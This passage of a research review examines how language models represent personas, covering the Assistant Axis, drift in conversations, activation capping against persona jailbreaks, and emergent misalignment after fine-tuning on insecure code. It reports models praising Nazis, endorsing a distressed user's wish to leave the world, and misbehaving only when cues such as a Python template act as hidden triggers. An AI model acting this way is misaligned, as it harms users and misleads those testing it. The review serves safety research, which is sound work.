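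Here Carson and Reisizadeh also tried a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small neural network with a continuous memory. A GRU can follow a curved path without any separate states, so it is a much better comparison than a single linear rule. For Llama, its *R*² was 0.48, compared with 0.72 for the three-state model. This is the most direct evidence for separate states in the reasoning studies, but I would not rely on it heavily. Elsewhere they report a GRU score of 0.57 to 0.58, and a better-trained network might close more of the gap. The inserted prompts are also a problem, because a sudden change in the input can make activations jump without any hidden state.

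### Steps and ramps

Some switches happen with no new input at all. Asked to name as many animals as they can, language models tend to list several of one kind, such as farm animals, before moving on to another, such as sea animals. Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, trained probes to detect these changes of category in five models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, at the best layer for each position, the AUROC was 0.72 just before the switch and 0.87 at the switch itself. (AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random switch above a random non-switch, so guessing gives 0.5.)

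The lower score, 0.72, is more interesting because it comes from before the switch. It means that the activations contain some sign of the coming switch, though not a reliable one. By the time of the switch, the new animal is already in the text, so the probe may only be detecting that it differs from the previous one.

The warning also builds up gradually. As a model named more animals of one kind, its activations moved further along the direction that predicted a switch. A switch also became more likely as fewer unnamed animals from the current category remained among the 25 words most active in the middle layers. This looks like the simple thermostat, where a quantity changes gradually until it crosses a threshold. Steering along the direction raised Gemma's switch rate from 29% to 70%, or cut it to 7%, and Leckie and colleagues compared these effects with those of random pushes of the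 same size. The direction affects switching, but that does not require the model to have separate states.

Averaging could still be hiding sudden steps in single lists. Neuroscientists have long debated the same question about recordings of brain activity. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* compared a step and a ramp on single trials, and each fit about half of the trials better. Making the same comparison on single lists would be a useful next test for language models.

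### Same input, different history

A more decisive test checks whether behavior depends on history, as the two-limit thermostat's output does. An investigator can give a flexible, smooth model the current activation and check whether adding the previous state's label improves its predictions on new data. If the labels only mark segments of a curve, the activation already determines the segment, so the label adds nothing. If two runs with the same activation later behave differently, something other than that activation is carrying their history.

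In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on behavior. On one of two benchmarks, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and 33% of the time otherwise, in conversations where each question resembled the last. A persistent state could explain this gap, but so could the questions, since similar questions tend to get similar responses. When the researchers held the question fixed in Llama-3.1-8B and compared conversations by the previous response, the gap fell from 57 points to 17 on that benchmark and from 59 to 5 on the other. The larger gaps are averages over three models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from the questions. Persona drift likewise depended mostly on the user's latest message.

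Even a 17-point gap doesn't require a hidden state, because the earlier refusal is still in the text. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) found that activations at the predictive layer had almost no tendency to keep moving in the same direction from word to word. The model computes each word almost from scratch, using the full context. A longer-lasting state could still exist in other layers or in the stored keys and values.

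Another way to look for memory is to increase the evidence for a persona until the model switches, then add evidence against it until the model switches back. If the two switches happen at different levels of evidence, the system shows hysteresis. But hysteresis alone doesn't establish separate states. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) gave an agent an explicit emotional state, stored outside the language model, and compared its decline with its recovery. A version with no memory followed the same path in both directions by construction. Simple carry-over from one step to the next was enough to make the two paths differ, even though the emotional state could vary continuously.

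An investigator could distinguish separate states from slow, continuous memory by measuring how long a difference between two runs lasts. They could start both runs on identical text, push the activations of one for a few sentences, then stop and give both the same neutral text. With continuous memory, the runs should drift back together after a push of any size. With two separate states, the effect of a small push should fade, but a push just past some critical size should leave the run in the other state. Both runs need the same text because their own differing answers could otherwise keep them apart. Neither the reasoning studies nor the animal-list study included such a test.

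## Finding the direction that separates one persona from another

Researchers usually find the direction that separates two personas by subtracting one persona's average activations from the other's. This method, called difference in means, produced the best-known persona direction, the Assistant Axis.

### The recipe

Suppose an investigator wants the direction that separates a model's default assistant character from a pirate. They write several system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that tell the model to be a pirate, and several that tell it to answer as itself. They ask the same questions under every prompt. Another language model then judges the answers, and the investigator drops those in which the pirate never really appeared. For each remaining answer *x*, they average the activations at one layer over the answer's tokens, which gives a single vector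 *a*(*x*). If *D* is the set of default answers and *P* the set of pirate answers, the direction is

$$v=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}a(x)-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P}a(x)$$

The projection of a new answer onto *v* then measures how assistant-like it is.

Because both sets of answers respond to the same questions, subtracting their averages cancels most of the subject matter. When no matched answers exist, the usual substitute, according to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), is to subtract the average of the whole dataset from the average of the examples that show the behavior. If those examples make up a share *q* of the dataset, the result is the difference between the averages with and without the behavior, multiplied by 1 − *q*, so it points the same way as that difference. However, it may also reflect subject matter, because the examples with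 the behavior may be about different things from the rest.

The judge keeps failed attempts out of the average. If the model ignores the pirate prompt 40% of the time, an unfiltered *v* will be about 40% too short. But filtering can also undo the matching. If a model drops the pirate voice for medical questions, none of the remaining pirate answers will be about medicine, and part of *v* will separate medical answers from other answers.

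*TopoSteer* (2026), a study of how to choose layers for steering, gives two reasons for using difference in means: it has no settings to tune, and earlier experiments suggest that its directions change behavior more effectively than those from trained probes. But difference in means isn't always the best way to tell two sets of activations apart. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary within a persona, the best linear classifier uses the whitened difference, Σ<sup>−1</sup>*v*.

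For example, suppose the pirate prompt shifts two measurements by 1 each, and within each persona the first measurement has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 25. The two personas' averages lie 0.4 standard deviations apart along the plain difference, (1, 1), and 1.0 apart along the whitened difference, (1, 0.04), which gives little weight to the noisy second measurement. This makes whitening worth trying for a detector. There is less reason to use it for changing the model's behavior, since the plain difference is the change that the persona prompt makes.

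### Layer, token position and contrast set

The direction can differ a lot between layers. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six personas, such as evil, humorous and sycophantic, throughout Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The direction in the residual stream changed gradually over the early layers. It turned sharply at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, then stayed nearly constant, so a direction computed before the turn is a poor guide to activations after it.

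A layer can also be too late for steering to work well. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) left out layer 29 of the 34-layer Gemma-3-4B because steering there had little effect, with too few layers left to act on the change.

At any layer, the average shift may also fail to represent the shifts for individual questions. If half the questions shift the activation in one direction and the other half shift it at a right angle, the average points diagonally between the two and matches neither. An investigator can check for this by comparing each question's shift with *v*.

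The token position matters because an activation describes the text only up to that token. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) looked for a direction that separates tests from real use. A fixed position often held a padding token (filler that makes texts equally long) or the marker that ends the text, so the paper instead read activations at the closing parenthesis of the chosen multiple-choice answer, located separately for each model.

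Averaging over the whole answer avoids that mistake but weakens brief signals. One of the role-play features that Danilov and colleagues found is active on only 1% to 3% of tokens, so an average over all tokens would shrink it by a factor of at least 30. An average also can't show where in the answer a switch happened.

Choosing the contrast set is the hardest part, because *v* contains everything that differs between the two sets. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a task in which a model labels one sentence as following from another or contradicting it. If the model fails mostly on one label, subtracting its failures from its successes mainly captures the difference between the labels and very little about the reasoning. Balancing the labels in both sets is one remedy.

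With personas, the equivalent risk is that a feature responds to the wording of the prompt rather than to the persona. Danilov and colleagues replaced "You are" with "You're" or "Respond as" and dropped features that no longer responded.

### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues applied the recipe to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another model, they wrote 275 roles, including *gamer*, *oracle* and *hive*, and five system prompts for each. They also wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what they think of people who take credit for others' work. Asking every question with each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. For the default assistant, they asked the same questions with each of four neutral system prompts and once without a system prompt, which also gave 1,200 answers.

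A judge labeled each answer as full, partial or no role-play. Lu and colleagues averaged the full and partial answers separately, so one role could produce two vectors. They required at least ten answers per vector, which is a low minimum because ten answers cover at most ten of the 240 questions. This gave them 377 to 463 vectors per model, all from the middle layer.

In a principal component analysis of these vectors, four components accounted for 70% of the variation in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions. Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence for such a low-dimensional persona space promising but limited, because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models. Persona is also a minor part of what activations contain, since the persona components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in ordinary chat.

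The first component has characters such as *bard*, *ghost* and *leviathan* at one end, and *evaluator*, *reviewer* and *consultant* at the other. The roles have similar positions along it in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. On a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles, the default assistant is only 0.03 from the nearest end of this component, compared with between 0.27 and 0.50 on each of the next nine.

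Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as a difference in means, the average default activation minus the average of the full role-play vectors. Its cosine similarity to the first component (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the difference in means over the first component because in another model, Llama 3.1 70B, the default assistant did not lie at the end of that component.

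Only one end of this axis represents a particular character. The other end is an average of ghosts, pirates and hermits, and there is no reason to expect a model to have a character there. When Lu and colleagues steered models strongly toward that end, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, theatrical prose, while Qwen often described itself as having an invented human life.

The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through the base version and got a nearly identical first component (cosine similarity 0.93). Both versions processed the same text, which may account for some of the similarity. Steering is better evidence. When they steered two base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious callings.

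### Drift in ordinary conversations

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave the Assistant end without a jailbreak by having three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play human users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The models under test had no system prompt.

Coding and writing conversations mostly kept the models near the Assistant end, although Gemma drifted somewhat on writing. Therapy and philosophy conversations moved all three models well away from that end, whichever model played the user. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model reflect on its own workings, and requests for a particular authorial voice caused the most drift. Technical questions, editing and practical how-to requests kept the model near the Assistant end.

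Fifteen turns is short for coding work, where an agent may take hundreds of steps. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers long coding sessions with 23 models from 10 organizations and reports substantial persona drift in some of the models. In a test of up to 1,500 steps, some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. Drift was judged from the models' text rather than from their positions on the Assistant Axis, but the results suggest that coding keeps a model in character only for a while.

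Lu and colleagues tested whether drift leads to harmful answers. For each model, they combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns. They then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, each in a separate conversation. The second answer was harmful more often when the first lay farther from the Assistant end of the axis. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for 15% to 27% of the variation in how often the second answer was harmful.

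The roles *angel* and *demon* show why the correlation isn't higher. Both lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. Answers near the Assistant end very rarely led to harm, so a high projection suggests that harm is unlikely. A low projection means the model has probably left its default character, but it doesn't identify the new one.

A more specific axis might help. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) used harmful and harmless personas to build axes for deception and sycophancy. Across ten datasets, probes trained on positions along such axes generalized better to new data than probes trained on raw activations.

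### Does the model remember its position?

The user's latest message predicts a model's position on the axis well (*R*² of 0.53 to 0.77), but barely predicts the change since the previous answer (*R*² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues got these figures using embeddings (vectors that summarize meaning) of about 15,000 user messages per model.

In the measurements, the latest message explains the model's position better than it explains the change in position. The reverse would be true if drift were a running total, with each message pushing the model some distance from wherever it already was. If those pushes were independent and similar in size, the latest message at the tenth turn would explain all of the change but only a tenth of the position.

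A model without memory would give roughly the observed numbers. In such a model, the position depends only on the latest message and some random noise. If the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and successive messages are unrelated, it will explain about 33% of the variation in the change, because the change also depends on the previous message. Messages in a real conversation tend to resemble each other, and if the effects of successive messages have a correlation of 0.5, the share drops to 12%.

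A persistent state could also produce these results. The messages came from all four kinds of conversation, and a message about grief is a strong sign of a therapy-like conversation. If a model entered a different state early in such conversations and stayed there, almost any later message would predict its position, and there would be little change left to explain. The results are therefore strong evidence against a running total, but only weak evidence against a persistent state. A better test would apply the earlier check for history to one kind of conversation at a time.

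A case study by Lu and colleagues is evidence against locking in. After a jailbreak prompt cast Qwen as an information broker who helps with insider trading, the projection dropped. Questions about the broker's background lowered it further, while ordinary requests for explanations raised it. After enough explanations, the projection was back in the normal range, and Qwen, which had consistently complied before, refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns.

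Other behavior can continue after the prompt that caused it is gone. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports this for models that start to encourage a user's dependence on them. The pattern persists through the conversation history, so the earlier text may be enough to sustain it. *ContextEcho* reports that compaction, in which a program shortens the history of a long session, did not reliably reset persona drift.

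### A feature that looks like a switch

Average positions on an axis can hide a sudden change in one component. Danilov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such components, using 42,500 samples from Gemma-3-4B. In each sample, the model answered as itself, answered as one of four personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot or a dog), or wrote a story.

One feature was active in 7.7% of the default answers and in 91% to 100% of the role-play ones, depending on the persona. When active, it was about as strong in both, averaging 52 for the default assistant and between 55 and 70 for the personas. A second feature was active in 4.3% of default answers and in nearly all answers from three of the personas, but in only 45% of those from the teacher, the persona most like the default assistant in style.

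Steering along the two features moved the model between speaking as a character and describing that character from outside, as an assistant would. Danilov and colleagues call the first of these Immersive Simulation Mode. It sometimes appeared in default answers when the user expressed strong emotion. When the emotion was stress, for example, the second feature was active 23% of the time. In longer emotional conversations, Gemma entered the mode at once, while Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it over several turns.

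The first feature looks more like a discrete switch than any other persona evidence so far. But part of its on-off pattern comes from the kind of autoencoder Danilov and colleagues used, which sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. They describe the mode as spread over several features and possibly graded.

They also found that the personas add to the assistant more than they replace it. A feature that makes the model validate the user's emotions was active in at least 99.5% of answers from the default assistant and all four personas. Characters in stories mostly lacked such assistant features. A model that takes on a persona may therefore keep many of its usual features, which would make it easier to return the model to the default assistant.

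### Activation capping

If leaving the Assistant end makes harmful answers more likely, keeping the model near it should reduce them. Constant steering toward the Assistant does this, but it changes every token, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore propose activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a threshold *τ*:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

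Here *h* is the activation, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection. If the projection is 2 and the cap is 5, the minimum of 2 − 5 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3*v* and the projection becomes 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays the same.

This cap sets a lower limit, despite its name. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses "cap" for an upper limit and "floor" for a lower one, and applies both to a model's written reasoning.

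Lu and colleagues varied the threshold and the layers to find good settings. Capping a single layer had little useful effect. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, which are later than the middle layer where they had mapped the personas. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of projections in 912,000 earlier answers, which they say is also roughly the average for default answers. If so, the cap must slightly alter many ordinary answers, since some fall below that average.

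With these settings, harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Anthropic, which ran one of the two programs behind the research, gives the figure as "roughly 50%" in its summary. The reduction is relative, so jailbreaks that originally succeeded 65% to 89% of the time would still succeed 26% to 35% of the time. The effect on new jailbreaks would probably be somewhat smaller, because the figure comes from the best settings found in a search.

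With capping, performance held up on benchmarks of instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU Pro), grade-school math (GSM8K) and emotional intelligence (EQ-Bench), and some scores rose slightly. But benchmarks can miss damage to the writing. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scores on MMLU, an older knowledge test, stayed within 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at steering strengths that made the answers incoherent. IFEval scores fell, but only after the writing had started to break down. Capping is a milder intervention than strong steering, but a direct check of coherence would still be useful.

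Lu and colleagues also replayed several conversations with the same user messages and the cap on. In one, Llama had originally endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With the cap, it recognized the distress and encouraged the user to seek contact with other people. In the conversation about consciousness, the capped Qwen hedged and did not encourage the user's delusions. The user messages can't explain these differences because they were identical, although a real user might have replied differently to the calmer answers.

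### The axis in other languages

Lu and colleagues computed the axis only in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) repeats their method for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. This smaller set was enough in English, where it produced an axis with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one.

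Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with an average of 0.743. Sampling noise explains little of Swahili's low similarity. Two independent English runs had a similarity of 0.969, and two Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886. If the noise in the runs is independent, correcting for it raises the Swahili figure only from 0.378 to about 0.41. The Swahili and English axes still overlap substantially, because random directions in a space this large have a similarity close to 0.

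The differences follow how much text a language has on the web, measured by its share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive.

| Share of web pages | Average similarity to English axis | Answers in full role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | 0.846 | 82% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 0.777 | 68% |
| Under 0.1% | 0.577 | 38% |

The last column suggests another explanation. A model that is bad at playing roles in Swahili may give a different axis because it plays pirates and ghosts differently, even if its assistant is the same. Yoo and colleagues averaged only full role-play answers, but the trend remained when they used all answers without a judge. They also found it in the default answers alone, which involve no role-play. The translations are another source of doubt, because a language model translated every prompt and nobody checked the results.

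Chinese is an exception. Its axis has a similarity of only 0.621 to the English axis, despite the language's large share of web pages. It is also the longest of the 31 axes, so the default assistant is unusually far from the roles. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, so its training data probably contains much more Chinese than Common Crawl does. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an additional rule-following element.

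For capping, the position of the default answers matters more than the angle of the axis. Yoo and colleagues projected each language's average default activation onto the English axis, and only English was above the English threshold. In the other 30 languages, the cap would alter ordinary answers, most strongly in the languages with the least text. Each language would therefore need its own threshold.

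The angle made little difference to behavior. Yoo and colleagues tested nine languages, combining a role-play jailbreak with 315 harmful requests, and steered the model along either the English axis or the language's own. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help 51% of the time. Strong steering toward the Assistant cut this to 23%. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate by an average of only 2.1 percentage points more along a language's own axis than along the English one. Most of the effect apparently comes from the part that the axes share.

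### Attention heads that set the style

A direction shows where activations differ, but not which parts of the model produce that difference. To find them, Izawa and colleagues applied difference in means to the output of every attention and MLP sublayer, then steered these outputs one at a time. Steering elicited the persona strongly only at the attention layers where the direction changes sharply. Steering the MLP outputs had little effect.

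They then divided the attention output among its heads. Let *c*<sub>*i*</sub> be the difference in means for what head *i* writes to the residual stream, and let *c* be the sum over all heads in the layer. The score of a head is

$$s_i=\langle c_i,c\rangle$$

The scores add up to the squared length of *c*, so each one measures how much of the layer's persona direction comes from its head. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six personas. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads.

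When Qwen was told to adopt a persona, setting the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then also in layers 15 and 19, sharply lowered the persona scores. Removing random heads had no such effect, and coherence and MMLU scores held steady. The three heads in layer 20 are therefore important, but heads in other layers contribute too.

Steering the three heads also did less damage than steering the whole residual stream. Izawa and colleagues compared five places to intervene by how strongly each could amplify or suppress a persona while the text stayed coherent. The heads were best or tied for best in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. The three exceptions in Llama all involved amplifying harmful traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination). Harmful content may depend on more of the model than a humorous or passionate style does.

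The sharp turn at these layers happens from one layer to the next while the model computes a single token, and it recurs for every token even if the persona stays the same. This makes it different from a switch in behavior, which happens from one token or turn to another. The heads could still help cause a switch if something in the text changes what they write. The experiments compared a persona prompt with a neutral one, but did not follow the heads through a conversation in which the persona changed.

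Two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, also have style modulation heads, but these heads are spread across several layers, and in Gemma the persona direction turns sharply more than once.

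## Explaining personas that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can change a model's persona without any role-play prompt or long conversation. In the best-known case, emergent misalignment, developers train a model on bad behavior in one narrow area and it starts to behave badly in many others. To explain the change, an investigator has to compare the model's weights from before and after the training.

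### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. Every answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates: 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, and 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. (In this test, an answer counts as misaligned if a judge model scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and high enough for coherence, which excludes gibberish.)

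Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users who gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to matter.

Later work found the effect well beyond code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and also after reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model couldn't have picked up malice from the wording of example answers. Some of the models trained this way mentioned taking on a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

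The strength of the effect varies a lot. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 17% to 35% in four open models trained on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on the original insecure code, the rates were only 1.8% to 5.2%. The educational version gave 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of the original result.

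### Measuring what moved

One way to compare the two models is to project both onto a persona vector. Chen and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025. As Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they come from the difference between a model's activations under an evil system prompt and under a kind one. An investigator gives the same prompts to the model before and after fine-tuning, averages the activations *a* for each, and computes the shift along the vector *v*:

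$$\Delta_v=\frac{\langle \bar a_{\text{after}}-\bar a_{\text{before}},\,v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A positive value means the model moved toward the evil persona. If each model processes its own answers, part of the shift may come from differences in the text. Running the same answers through both models removes that part.

A persona vector only covers a trait that someone thought to name. Wang and colleagues searched more widely, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features they had trained on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000. They looked for features that made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models better behaved when subtracted, while keeping incoherent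 answers to 10% or less.

Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues call the strongest the "toxic persona" feature. It ranked tenth by its rise in activation, and it responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreaks that ask for a persona. Its rise separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in their comparison, though they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features. Several of the other features concern sarcasm, and they have different effects. For example, the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more crimes but not make more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature could increase factual errors.

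The same feature was also already substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. This resembles the simple thermostat, though the grader's cutoff may account for part of the delay.

### Why the biggest change may not be the cause

Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature search with a better baseline. They compared a model fine-tuned on harmful answers with one fine-tuned on good answers from the same domain, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel. For feature *i*, the shift is the difference in average activation:

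$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i^{\text{harmful}}-\bar z_i^{\text{good}}$$

Depending on the model and layer, 7% to 27% of features changed, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the total change. Most of the 200 features that rose or fell the most tracked things unrelated to alignment, such as conversation structure or particular tokens.

Vetter and colleagues then read descriptions of the features and picked about 30 per model that seemed relevant, such as those for manipulation or refusal. About 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering, while random features from the same top 200 almost never did. The descriptions therefore helped identify effective features, but a feature's rank within the top 200 did not predict how well it worked. Steering with one feature in Gemma 3 27B, which responds to attempts to turn the assistant "evil", produced 62% misaligned answers, compared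 with at most 35% from fine-tuning itself. A feature can thus have a strong effect when used for steering without being the main reason that a fine-tuned model misbehaves.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select features by their estimated effect on a particular answer. Let *d* be a feature's direction, *a* the activation at a prompt token, *ā* the average activation over many prompts, and *g* the gradient of the loss, which shows how a small change in the activation would affect it. The loss is lower when the answer is more probable. The feature's score at that token is

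$$\delta=-(g\cdot d)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d\big)$$

If a feature's activation is 3 units above its average, and each further unit would lower the loss by 0.2, its score is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. A feature that is 10 units above average but has no effect on the loss scores zero, although a ranking by activation would put it first. To isolate misbehavior, the method subtracts a feature's score on a good answer from its score on a bad answer to the same prompt, then averages the differences over many such pairs.

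With 35 pairs, the 100 highest-scoring features included more that could steer misalignment up or down than the 100 features whose activation had changed most. The method needs only one model, but that model must give both good and bad answers. The formula is also a linear approximation, so it works badly on the flat part of an S-shaped curve, where a small change in activation has almost no effect but a large change might.

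Searching only for features that became more active would also miss those that became less active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that training on bad advice weakened features for explaining things and giving practical advice. The feature that weakened most is normally strongest on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. But suppressing such features in the original model often caused little misalignment. This fits the earlier finding that distance from the Assistant does not determine which character replaces it. Personas created by prompts may work differently, since Danilov and colleagues found that Gemma kept most of its assistant features while playing a role.

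### Repairs that hide the problem

After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on fewer than 200 examples of secure code, almost none of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well. However, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, so it had retained some of what it learned before this training.

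In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether repaired models stay well behaved in contexts that resemble the bad training data. They trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful chat, or on the code first and the chat afterward. Then they asked the usual eight questions, with and without a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. They also retested models trained on the educational version of the code, adding a note that the answer was for a class. The table gives the share of misaligned answers.

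| Model and training data | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code, 10% chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% insecure code, 80% chat | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code, 10% chat | under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 chats | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, educational insecure code | near 0% | 7.1% |

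Mixing good and bad examples is the clearest failure. If all the bad examples involve code and all the good ones are chats, a model can fit both by learning to misbehave only around code. The Python template then acts like a planted trigger, even though nobody intended one. The misbehavior is still broad, because the questions asked with the template aren't about code.

The evidence against training on chats afterward is much weaker. The 0.41% rate represents about 10 answers out of 2,400, from only two of the eight questions. That training seems to have removed nearly all the misalignment, even with the cue present.

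The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, 20% of the total, contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Dubiński and colleagues found that models misbehaved when prompts used the Python template, even with only 5% insecure code in the training mix. So when the toxic persona feature rose at 5% bad data, the model may already have been misbehaving in contexts that nobody had tested, and the feature may have been detecting that rather than giving an early warning.

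### Inoculation prompts

Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior look expected. Training then does less to change how the model behaves without the instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this on a dataset of 3,000 harmless examples and 90 whose answers matched Hitler's biography. The questions in those 90 all asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked to give its name in that format.

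They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without the instruction, seven gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back. Results differed greatly between training runs. With another inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test instruction had very similar wording.

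Training a model on its own answers reduced misalignment in some cases. GPT-4.1 was trained to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the prompt was present at test time, 11.6% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but neither change removed it entirely.

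### Testing a repaired model

Asking the same questions more times won't reveal this kind of problem. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 800 independent tries, its true rate of misaligned answers on those questions is probably below 0.4%. But GPT-4o also stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions after training on 90% insecure code, and it misbehaved a quarter of the time with the template.

A tester needs prompts that use the format, topics and system prompts of the training data. If the developers used an inoculation prompt, the tests should include that prompt, variations on it and its opposite. The original model and a model fine-tuned on good data should get the same prompts, because some cues could cause misbehavior even without the harmful fine-tuning. A tester without access to the training data has to search for the cue. The tester also needs results for each question, not just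 an average, because some questions got more misaligned answers when a moderate share of the training data was insecure code than when a high share was.

Nadaf adds an internal check by pushing the repaired model's activations toward the bad persona and measuring how strong a push brings the misbehavior back. If the repair removed the tendency, this should take a stronger push than before. After Nadaf edited a model's weights to remove the persona, a push of the same strength as before still brought the misbehavior back. The test measured the probability of prewritten bad answers, so it doesn't show how often the model would generate such answers.

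### Does the training recruit an existing character?

According to the persona account, a model learns about many kinds of authors and characters in pretraining. Insecure code with no warning is more likely to come from a malicious or reckless author, so training on it strengthens that character. The character then affects answers on every subject. If this account is right, the relevant structure should exist before fine-tuning, and a harmless explanation for the bad answers should weaken the effect.

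Nadaf tested the first prediction in Qwen2.5-14B by running the model on identical answers under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this in four domains and, for each, kept four directions that together form a subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random ones.

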